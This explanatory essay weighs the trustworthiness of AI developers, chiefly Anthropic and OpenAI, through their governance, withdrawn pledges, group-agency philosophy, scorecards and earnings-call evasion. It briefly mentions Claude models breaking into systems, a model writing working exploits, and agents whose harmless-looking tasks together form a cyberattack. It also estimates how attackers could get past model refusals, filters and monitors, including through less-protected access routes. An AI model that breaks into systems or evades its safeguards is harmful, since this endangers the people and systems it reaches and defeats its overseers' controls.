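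Later events partly supported the essay. Its author had asked employees whether the leadership would break its promises if it risked falling behind, and within three months Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone. He had also asked whether the leadership would draw attention to the promises it dropped, and this time it did. Amodei reversed direction on regulation, from wanting laws limited to transparency in 2025 to calling in June 2026 for the government to have the power to block a model's release.

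### Who can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form doesn't make directors accountable to the public. The company therefore created the Trust, five people with no financial stake in Anthropic who would choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority.

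For years Anthropic described the Trust without publishing the agreement that governs it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe". It added that the required supermajority would grow over time, but the public didn't know how large a supermajority was required.

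AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* inferred from that gap that a few profit-minded investors might be able to reach the supermajority, since Amazon and Google had invested heavily and might hold enough shares. The mere threat of using it could keep the trustees from doing anything investors disliked. The author could hardly imagine why Anthropic would withhold the percentages unless they looked bad.

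Commenters disputed both steps. One thought "powerless" a huge overstatement, since an American president isn't powerless just because Congress can override a veto. He gave less than a 5% chance that investors could trivially overrule the Trust, for instance by a simple majority. Another suggested that Anthropic might be hiding terms that give the Trust strong powers, because new investors and customers would fear a repeat of the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman. A third objected that the major investors presumably knew the terms already.

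Anthropic employees said little. One of them, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, told the author that he expected the company to publish more about its governance. A commenter who had often asked staff to clarify Anthropic's commitments reported that they always said they weren't allowed to and referred him to the official documents, which didn't answer his questions. Meanwhile, the Trust was slow to fill vacancies after two trustees left, which suggested that it wasn't using much power, though it didn't prove that it lacked power.

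The company had been more forthcoming with people who feared a strong Trust. After OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson confirmed that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, even after it had chosen three of the five directors. This limit on the Trust's power would reassure investors but alarm people who wanted a check on Amodei.

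The prospectus of October 2026 finally described who votes on what. The table follows the account in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Class of share | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
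| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None on general matters, except where the law requires it |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |

The Trust has some power, because it chooses most of the board, and under ordinary company law a board can dismiss a chief executive. But thezvi, who read the filing closely, says the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. AI Lab Watch was right that somebody could hold "an axe over the Trust", but it had suspected Amazon and Google. Thezvi notes that both now receive Class N shares. The filing describes the structure Anthropic adopted for its stock-market listing, so it doesn't prove that the suspicion was wrong when AI Lab Watch published it.

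The analyst's question about the auditor now depends more on the founders than on the trustees. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains, so four of them can control it. Their holdings, listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, worth roughly $141 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal motive to protect the share price, but the remaining fifth would still be worth about $4 billion to each of them.

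Anthropic defends the founders' control as protecting the mission from market pressure, and it told investors that its structure might lead to decisions that hurt the share price. That control could help an auditor whose findings delayed a launch, though less so if the founders themselves wanted to launch. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL, adds that Anthropic used an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The board also has a safety and risk committee, consisting of the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and a former White House official.

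### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 two watchdogs, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, an online archive of press reports, company documents, legal papers and statements by former staff. The groups argued that OpenAI had drifted from its founding promises and that its leadership and governance fell short of what its mission required. They said they had taken no money from OpenAI's competitors.

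The critics' charge about profits is their best supported. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it took investors' money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would remove the cap. He said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, he also dropped an earlier plan for the nonprofit to give up control. When OpenAI finished restructuring that October, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and held about 26% of the shares.

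OpenAI dropped a financial limit that it had once advertised as protection for the public. The nonprofit kept the formal control that critics had feared it would lose, though critics and two state officials may deserve some of the credit. The Midas Project later organised an open letter with seven questions for the company about its restructuring.

The material on Altman's character depends more on recollection. It includes doubts about his leadership that former senior colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, reportedly expressed. OpenAI's main answer is a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The company announced in March 2024 that the review had found his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't weigh the review's evidence against the colleagues' accounts. Those accounts establish that people who had worked closely with Altman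 distrusted him, which an analyst should take seriously, but a claim that he deceived someone on a particular occasion needs dates and documents. Much of the archive is also earlier journalism that the analyst may already have counted.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a more specific allegation in February 2026, which Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke California's SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required at that rating. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

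Only a court could decide whether OpenAI broke the law, but the argument doesn't depend on anyone's memory or motives, because both sides rely on the same published sentences. The argument is also a warning about the White House accord. If a company can explain what its promise meant after releasing the model, the analyst should ask for the exact conditions before the release.

### A statement on the eve of the share sale

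On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a short statement against the company. The National quoted its conclusion, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," and got no immediate comment from Anthropic. The signers accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that served its own interests. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the center's *AISN #86*.

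The signers included Nobel laureates, researchers who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up. That range makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction, though one signer, Igor Babuschkin, had co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. The number of signers adds little evidence about the company, because they were mostly judging the same public record.

Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* ("Anthropic is not a safe AI company", 2026) pointed out that the claim in its title is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. A few weeks earlier, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, though it questioned the company's methods for showing this. Both judgements can be right if current models aren't yet capable of catastrophe and the company is behaving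 recklessly about future ones.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

The statement's charge about weakened pledges relies mainly on the February 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The 2023 policy committed the company not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required protections, whatever its competitors did. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening earlier commitments.

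Anthropic defended the change by arguing that a cautious developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the cautious one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic, told TIME that it made little sense to stay bound by such promises while competitors raced ahead. In 2023 the company had hoped that other developers and governments would adopt similar rules, but by 2026 it thought this had largely not happened. It also believed that no single company could meet some of the strictest security requirements. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

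This reasoning is coherent and could be correct. But a promise to stop alone matters only when competitors keep going. Anthropic made its promise in a year when OpenAI was ahead and had made no such promise, so the risk of stopping alone was already obvious. People who relied on the promise expected Anthropic to accept that risk, and it decided not to. The change is therefore a reason to trust its other promises less when they require sacrifice, even if its leaders honestly changed their minds.

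It is weaker evidence that Anthropic is worse than its competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The conditions include acknowledging the change publicly and keeping its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether others did, and xAI loosened its own wording that year. Anthropic had said since October 2024 that it might lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor reached a dangerous capability first.

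When developers with different leaders and histories all loosen the same kind of promise, the shared cause is probably competition. An analyst should therefore lower her estimate for every signer of the accord, not only Anthropic, though Anthropic's reputation depended more on the pledge. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports a harsher view from Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist. She thinks Anthropic has always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about present harms, and is now dropping a "veneer of safety". So on her account, the pledge never protected people from the harms that mattered most.

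### What Anthropic told investors about self-improvement

The Center for AI Safety used Anthropic's prospectus to show that self-improving AI is part of the business plan. The company wrote there that its faster development was "strengthening our leadership position". In thezvi's reading, self-improvement is the core of the plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Mint reported that Claude accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September.

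The prospectus is strong evidence of what Anthropic intends, but weaker evidence of hypocrisy. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, complained that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but boast to investors "in private" about racing towards self-improvement. However, the filing was public and contained both the warnings and the boast. Anthropic had also said publicly that full self-improvement might make it easier for humans to lose control of AI. On this record, Anthropic is openly doing something it describes as dangerous. Whether that is reckless depends on whether one accepts its argument that others would do it anyway, and less carefully.

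The most useful document on lobbying is a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices in 2026 and that then leaked. Critics objected that it would override important state laws and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company wanted only narrow limits on state law, in exchange for a stronger national standard (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators, which is welcome for anyone who cares about outside audits but also concedes that the draft was unclear on this point.

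### Sincere leaders in a race

Several close observers of Anthropic think its leaders mean what they say. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) responded to David Sacks, who had called the company's warnings a strategy for regulatory capture. Albergotti drew on long experience of judging corporate claims and concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that the concern inside Anthropic was real but thought this made matters worse, because by building AI anyway the company makes it seem acceptable for anybody to do so.

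Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave similar testimony shortly after resigning in 2026. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, but said that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well and were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also reported the response of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

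Coxon had no reason to flatter his former employer, so his concession is good evidence against the theory that the safety talk is only marketing. The concession doesn't help Anthropic much with the promise to the auditor, because leaders who sincerely believe the world is safer if they win have a principled reason, as well as a commercial one, to override anything that might make them lose.

Amodei gave the fullest reply to this kind of criticism in October 2026, after Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published nine complaints. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, covers the exchange. Calvin's complaints included the withdrawn pledge, about $500 billion in computing deals, the draft bill, and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for Claude's break-ins and that Anthropic later walked back. Amodei treated the computing deals as ordinary business, conceded that Anthropic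 could have handled the letter and the bill better, and defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed costly things Anthropic had done for safety over the same year, including strict filters on biology questions, which annoy paying scientists, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control.

His list is as selective as his critics' lists, and thezvi, who admired much of it, thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to act as it did. One item directly relevant to the analyst's question is the delayed release of Anthropic's first Mythos-class models. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Until then it offered them only to a limited group of partners working on cyberdefence. Amodei estimated that Anthropic lost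 much of a several-month lead by waiting.

Anthropic began holding back a valuable model in the same month that it gave up its formal duty to pause. In those months it acted more cautiously than its new policy required, which is real evidence that it will sometimes delay a launch for safety. But Anthropic's own leaders decided when to start and end the delay. The promise in the White House accord would test whether they would accept a delay because an outsider had found a problem they had missed or thought unimportant.

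## Can a company made of many parts be judged as a whole?

The critic who called Anthropic untrustworthy argued that a system can have many parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole. One objection is that a single verdict, such as "fairly trustworthy", may not accurately describe any of the parts. An AI developer includes founders, a board, researchers, sales staff, lobbyists and investors, who often disagree. In the same week, a researcher may ask for more testing time, a salesperson may promise a customer the new model by Friday, and a lobbyist may tell a senator that the company welcomes oversight.

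The law treats a company as a single person that can sign contracts and be sued. That settles who pays when something goes wrong, but it doesn't help predict whether the company will give its auditor enough time.

### From the parts to the whole, and back

The fallacy of composition is to assume that a whole has some property because its parts have it. "Anthropic's researchers are honest, so its system cards are honest" is an example, because lawyers or executives may cut the researchers' findings before publication. The same mistake is possible with AI systems, since five AI agents may each do work that looks harmless but together amounts to a cyberattack.

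The fallacy of division is the opposite mistake of assuming that what is true of the whole is true of each part. Anthropic got the top grade in the July 2026 index, but the Future of Life Institute put OpenAI first for risk assessment. Similarly, OpenAI's decision to remove its cap on profits doesn't show that its safety researchers care mainly about money.

Inferences of both kinds are sometimes sound. If every director opposes a delay, the board will vote against it under almost any voting rule. Reasoning from the parts to the whole depends on whether the way the parts combine preserves the property they share. If researchers are honest and nobody else can cut their findings, their system card will be honest too. An analyst who wants to judge the company by its staff therefore has to know how the company turns their opinions into decisions.

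### A vote that no director agrees with

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-known reply to the objection in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an organisation with suitable procedures is a group agent, meaning it has aims and commitments that outsiders can attribute to the organisation itself, not only to its members. A puzzle about voting is central to their case.

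Suppose three directors must decide whether to delay a new model. They all agree that they should launch it unless it is dangerous and the danger is of a kind that requires delay.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Would such a danger require delay? | Should we delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

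Director B thinks the model is dangerous but would launch it anyway, perhaps to keep up with a rival. Director C would delay a dangerous model but thinks this one is safe. Each director is consistent, but no director holds all three of the views that win a majority, which are that the model is dangerous, that a dangerous model should be delayed, and that the company should not delay this one.

The board can escape the contradiction by voting only on the last question, and then it launches. If it instead votes on the first two questions and accepts what follows, it delays, even though two of the three directors oppose delay. The directors' opinions are the same either way, so the company's procedure determines the outcome. Someone who had interviewed all three directors still couldn't predict whether the company would launch without knowing which questions the board would vote on.

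Voting on each reason separately can be less cautious than voting on the decision itself. In Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, but each ground loses by two votes to one. The same could happen at an AI company whose safety framework required a delay for either a hacking danger or a biological one. If the board voted on each danger separately, it could launch a model that most of its members wanted to hold back.

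List and Pettit also proved a general result, which *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* discusses. No voting rule can guarantee that a group will answer all its questions consistently if the rule accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, gives every member equal influence and treats every question in the same way. To guarantee consistency, a company has to give up at least one of these conditions, and the simplest way is to let one person decide. If the chief executive decides alone, voting can't produce contradictory answers, but judging how the company handles launches then mostly means judging the chief executive.

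Other organisations hold themselves to their earlier decisions. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* summarises the argument that groups facing this problem keep their judgements consistent, as a single agent would, and so bear responsibility for them. If a board decided in March that a certain danger requires delay, and finds in June that its new model poses that danger, it has to delay or explain why it changed its rule. This holds even if all the directors have been replaced since March, which is why it makes sense to say the company made the promise.

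Sceptics reply that directors can vote tactically. Suppose the board votes on the reasons first, and Director B wants to launch. He can vote that the model is safe even though he believes it is dangerous. The board then finds the model safe by two votes to one and launches it. On this view, the group has no judgement of its own, only members competing to control what it does.

The tactic is realistic, and it should worry anyone who reads board minutes, because the minutes would record a finding of safety that two of the three directors privately reject. But the director had to lie about the danger only because he could not win any other way under the procedure. An outsider can therefore hold the company to its decision and still ask which members wanted it and why.

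Anthropic's founders have a real procedure of this sort. Any four of them can decide a vote on general shareholder matters, even if the other three and every public shareholder oppose them. You therefore couldn't predict the result from the average opinion of the shareholders, or even from the unanimous opinion of the public ones.

### Can anyone trust an organisation?

Even if a company can make a promise, people may only be able to rely on it, not trust it. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley asked whether we need to distinguish trust from mere reliance when we deal with groups, and tentatively answered that we don't.

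Hawley compared a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. The spokesperson is responsible for doing her job properly, not for whether the statement is true, and possibly no one in the group knows whether it is. But people designed, operate and maintain the machine, and we can blame them if it misleads us. We can do this without knowing their names, just as we can resent whoever wrote graffiti on the front door. Hawley thought that many of us do feel betrayed by organisations, and that it would be more appropriate to direct those feelings at the people responsible.

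Her comparison works well for a system card. Dozens of people contribute to the card, and few of them could vouch for every page. An analyst can learn more by asking how the company checks the card than whether the company is sincere.

In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) accepted part of this. He doubted that anger at BP over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed 11 workers, is quite like anger at a person, since a corporation can't feel the pain of those it has harmed. But he thought that trust involves more than reliance. A corrupt politician may rely on his country's weak courts to escape punishment, but nobody would say that he trusts them. Similarly, a rival could rely on an AI company to break its safety promises without trusting it.

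Bennett argues that trusting a group means relying on it because you think well of its commitments and its capacity to act on them. He also rejects Hawley's claim that groups don't freely choose their words. In his example, a resident who worries about pollution from a factory can believe the owner's public statements, study the evidence the owner gave the regulator, or test the water. An outsider to an AI company can likewise believe its blog post, study the results in its system card, or test the released model. Only someone who relies on the blog post has to take the company at its word, and the company can mislead her in a way it can't mislead someone who tests the model.

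In a doctoral thesis, Clark (2024) argues that organisations can be trustworthy in how they respond to people who rely on them. Someone takes on an obligation when she offers others her reliability as a reason to act. This fits the White House accord, because companies that promise outside audits give legislators a reason to hold off on requiring audits by law. A company can recognise and meet such an obligation without having feelings.

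Bennett and Clark seem closer to the truth about explicit promises, and Hawley about most of the other things a company publishes. The dispute matters less for the analyst's estimate than it might seem. A company's record and how it works also show its capacity to keep a promise, so she will study them whether she thinks of the company as a machine or as a party to a promise. The distinction matters after a failure, because a party that breaks a promise owes an explanation and perhaps a remedy, whereas a machine does not owe either.

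### The researcher who left and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon published his accusations against Anthropic and OpenAI on 8 September 2026, the day he resigned. Two colleagues who lead safety research at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with much of what he wrote but stayed at the company.

Coxon gave up money to speak. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, a competitor, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as sharply. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race might in future "skip steps in the oversight process".

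Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted the same distinction. Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Anthropic researcher leaves over fears of 'uncontrolled' AI"), based on Wall Street Journal reporting, he had moved from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He came to believe that no company could build human-level AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

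His testimony is limited because he spent four months on the early training of models and may never have seen how the company treats outside evaluators.

Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Marks wrote that AI developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He added that many of their staff "desperately want to slow down" and that senior employees are generally the most concerned, TheWrap (2026) reported. Marks stays because he hopes his research will make a catastrophe less likely.

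Both men spoke against their employer's commercial interest, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. AP got no immediate comment from Anthropic or OpenAI, but noted that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension."

An analyst who concludes that Anthropic will treat its auditor well because people like Hubinger and Marks work there commits the fallacy of composition. Marks's reason for staying would be just as good at a company that launches its models too early, since such a company needs safety researchers even more. If the analyst would expect to find sincere safety staff at 90% of companies that keep difficult promises and 80% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so finding such staff is weak evidence that a company keeps such promises.

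Staff can constrain a company if enough of them act together. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Altman soon returned as chief executive. If hundreds of Anthropic's researchers were ready to quit over an ignored warning from an auditor, their sincerity would be strong evidence about the company. The statements of September 2026 show only one person leaving, and two who agreed with much of his warning deciding that they could do more good by staying.

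Stanciuc called the situation a trap, because nobody believes they can stop alone. This is a reason not to judge "the AI industry" as a whole. Every company might be willing to stop if the others did, yet all of them might carry on, because the industry has no procedure for turning their separate views into one decision. A binding agreement to pause would create such a procedure. Until there is one, the analyst should judge the companies separately.

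### Who makes the final decision?

Sincere staff are a stronger reason to trust a company when they make the decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks of new models, but the company's leadership can override it, and the Future of Life Institute recommended removing that override. At Google DeepMind, the Institute could not tell which internal body, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

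Anthropic has been more explicit. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since replaced, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough below a danger threshold to need no stronger protections. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the same officer, but they had no vote on the decision.

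On 29 April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external review of the company's risk reports and gave it the power to approve the reviewers. If Anthropic wanted a friendly consultancy, it would now have to persuade trustees who have no financial stake in the company. That should make the analyst more confident that the reviewer will be independent. It should add less to her confidence that bad findings will delay a launch, because approving a reviewer doesn't ensure that the company will act on the findings.

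For that question, the views of the chief executive and the founders matter much more than those of several thousand employees. Marks's remark that senior people are the most worried is mildly reassuring, but they have decided to continue.

### One grade from six

Like a board, a scorecard has to combine several judgements into one. Readers can roughly repeat the Future of Life Institute's calculation from the letter grades it published for its six areas, counting a B as 3.0, a B- as 2.7, a C+ as 2.3, and so on down to 0 for an F.

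| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D- |
| Average of the letters | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.12 |
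| Published score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| Worst area | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |

Anthropic's letter grades, for example, are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The published scores are higher because the Institute used unrounded numbers and seems to round down when it assigns letters.

The order of the first four companies hardly depends on how much each area counts. When one company does at least as well as another in every area, it is fair to say it did better overall. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every area, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's throughout. The only room for a different order comes from the unrounded scores, which put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment.

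A company can score higher than another without doing well, and its average can rise without it improving. If Anthropic raised its information sharing grade from B+ to A+ while its existential safety grade fell from D+ to D-, its average would rise from 2.55 to about 2.62. Someone who worries mainly about human extinction could reasonably call that a decline.

Under the weakest-link rule, which counts only the worst area, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six companies get an F. The rule shows that no company had a good answer to the largest danger, which the average hides. But it discards so much information that Meta and Mistral both get an F, although Meta did better in five of the six areas. One harsh panel of reviewers could also pull down a company's overall grade, and a company with an F in one area couldn't raise that grade by improving in the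 others.

Averaging is fair when strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. A business that uses a chatbot for many small tasks can accept slightly worse summaries in return for better translations. Averaging is also fair when several marks measure the same thing, because their errors partly cancel out, as they did for the fifty intelligence analysts.

The worst part should count for more when a single failure can make the whole fail. The promise about the auditor is an example, because the company has to get several steps right to keep it. The percentages below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

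| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The company hires an independent auditor | 95% |
| It gives the auditor enough time | 80% |
| It provides the model it actually plans to release | 80% |
| The findings reach someone who can delay the launch | 90% |
| That person delays the launch if the findings are bad | 50% |

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole process works when the findings are bad is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 27%. The average of the steps is much higher, at 79%. Even the weakest-link rule, which would give 50%, is too generous, because the weakest step only sets an upper limit. More research would be most useful on the last step, where certainty would raise the 27% to about 55%. Certainty about the hiring of the auditor would raise it only to about 29%.

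### A product with several safeguards

AI products also have parts, but combining them can make the whole safer than any one part. Suppose a company sells a chatbot whose model complies with 10% of dangerous requests. A filter checks the answers before users see them and misses 10% of the bad ones, and a team monitoring for misuse misses 20% of what gets past the filter.

A harmful answer goes unnoticed only if all three safeguards fail. If their failures are independent, that happens for 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 of dangerous requests, or one in 500. The average failure rate of about 13% and the worst rate of 20% would both greatly overstate the danger, because the safeguards back each other up.

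The failures may not be independent, though. A disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter, particularly if the company built the filter from a similar model. If the filter misses half of the answers such requests produce, instead of a tenth, the rate rises to one in 100.

Monitoring may also come too late. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected to relying on methods for reading a model's reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The same applies to a product when the harm can't be undone. If the monitors read a conversation the next day, the user already has the instructions for the weapon. Only the model and the filter can stop a request in time, and they let 5% of dangerous requests through. Someone who tried fifty unrelated tricks would then have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, although the monitors may close the account after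 the first few attempts.

Attackers can also choose how to reach the model. If the company's own app has all three safeguards but some business customers get the model without the filter, an attacker will go through one of those customers. If anyone can download the model, an attacker can run it without the filter or the monitors. So safeguards on the same route back each other up, but the product is only as safe against a determined attacker as its least protected route.

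This is why verdicts on the model and the product can differ. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos could write working attacks on previously unknown software flaws, sometimes for under $50 a run. In June 2026, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, called Fable 5. Concluding from this that the underlying model was harmless would have been the fallacy of division. The safeguards didn't reassure the US Commerce Department, which within days ordered the company to suspend the product on national security grounds.

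### When a single verdict is fair

A single verdict on a company is fair when all its parts support the same judgment. Mistral got five Fs and a D-, so calling its published safety work poor doesn't misrepresent any area, although some of those grades reflect a lack of evidence. It is also fair when the same few people decide everything the reader cares about, as they may in a company whose founder controls both the votes and the launches.

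Some readers need a single verdict even when a company's parts differ. A researcher with a job offer, for example, can't join only the careful parts, so she has to combine the facts into one decision. She should weigh those facts by her own priorities. If she cares most about preventing extinction, the D+ for existential safety should matter more to her than the B+ for information sharing, whatever the overall grade.

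Most people who rely on a company for several things are better served by a profile, a separate verdict on each. A hospital might conclude that a developer is very likely to protect patient records, fairly likely to report a break-in by one of its models, and unlikely to delay an upgrade at the hospital's request. Averaging these verdicts would give the hospital a number it couldn't use. A profile is also easier to correct, because a new fact about incident reporting needn't change the verdict on patient records.

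The pension fund analyst is asking about one decision, so she needs something narrower still. She should name the people who will make it, list the steps that have to go right, and give most weight to evidence about the weakest ones. For Anthropic, that evidence is how the founders and the chief executive have reacted to unwelcome findings, and whether the Trust has used its new power over reviewers. For OpenAI, it is how often the leadership has overruled its Safety Advisory Group. The statements by Hubinger and Marks would need only a line or two.

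She should also note who made the decision she judged, because the people in charge can change. KSL reports that once most of Anthropic's founders are gone, their special voting share will end and the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Thezvi expects the Trust to run the company from then on. If that happens, even a careful judgment of the seven founders would tell her very little about the five trustees in charge.

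## How do companies decline to answer public questions?

The pension fund analyst could also write to the company and ask how many days its outside evaluators had with its last model. The company might give her a number, or it might send a link to a blog post, promise to share more soon, or not reply. A non-answer is a response, or a lack of one, that withholds the requested information. Some non-answers are obvious, but others read like answers, so it helps to know the common kinds before reading the company's reply.

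### What executives do on earnings calls

Executives of listed companies take questions from investment analysts every quarter, and the transcripts let researchers compare thousands of questions with their replies. *Non‐Answers During Conference Calls* (Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2021) used a program to identify explicit non-answers by their wording. About 11% of questions got one, a rate that was stable over time and similar across industries.

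Replies that decline to answer a question have been sorted into three groups. *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021) illustrates each one. An executive may refuse ("We don't disclose those numbers"), be unable to answer ("I don't have that information right now") or put the question off until after the call ("Let's take that discussion offline").

Executives were more likely to give a non-answer when a question had a negative tone, was complex, or asked for more detail. They also tended to avoid questions about performance, especially when results were poor, and about proprietary information, especially when competition was intense. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a politer question would have got an answer. An analyst may sound negative because the company has bad news, and the executive may be avoiding the question for the same reason.

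The program couldn't detect off-topic replies. Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025), in *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*, tried to catch those too. They used two language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, to examine 107,564 exchanges from the earnings calls of large American companies between 2019 and 2024. They then used GPT-4 to sort the non-answers into five classes: refusal, lack of information, legal affairs, recall (a promise to get back to the questioner) and irrelevant answers.

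The two models often disagreed, and GPT-4 found non-answers in about 23% more exchanges than Llama. When the researchers repeated the test 100 times on a sample, GPT-4's judgements matched 76% of the time and Llama's 69%. Newer models may be more consistent, but part of the problem is that people can reasonably disagree about whether a vague reply counts as an answer. Gow's 11% is therefore best read as the rate of open non-answers, not of all evasion.

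### Answering a different question

Politicians rarely say "I refuse to answer", so researchers have had to look for subtler evasions. In 1993 the psychologists Peter Bull and Kate Mayer published a study of eight television interviews that Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock gave during the 1987 British election campaign. Thatcher and Kinnock each failed to answer more than half of the questions.

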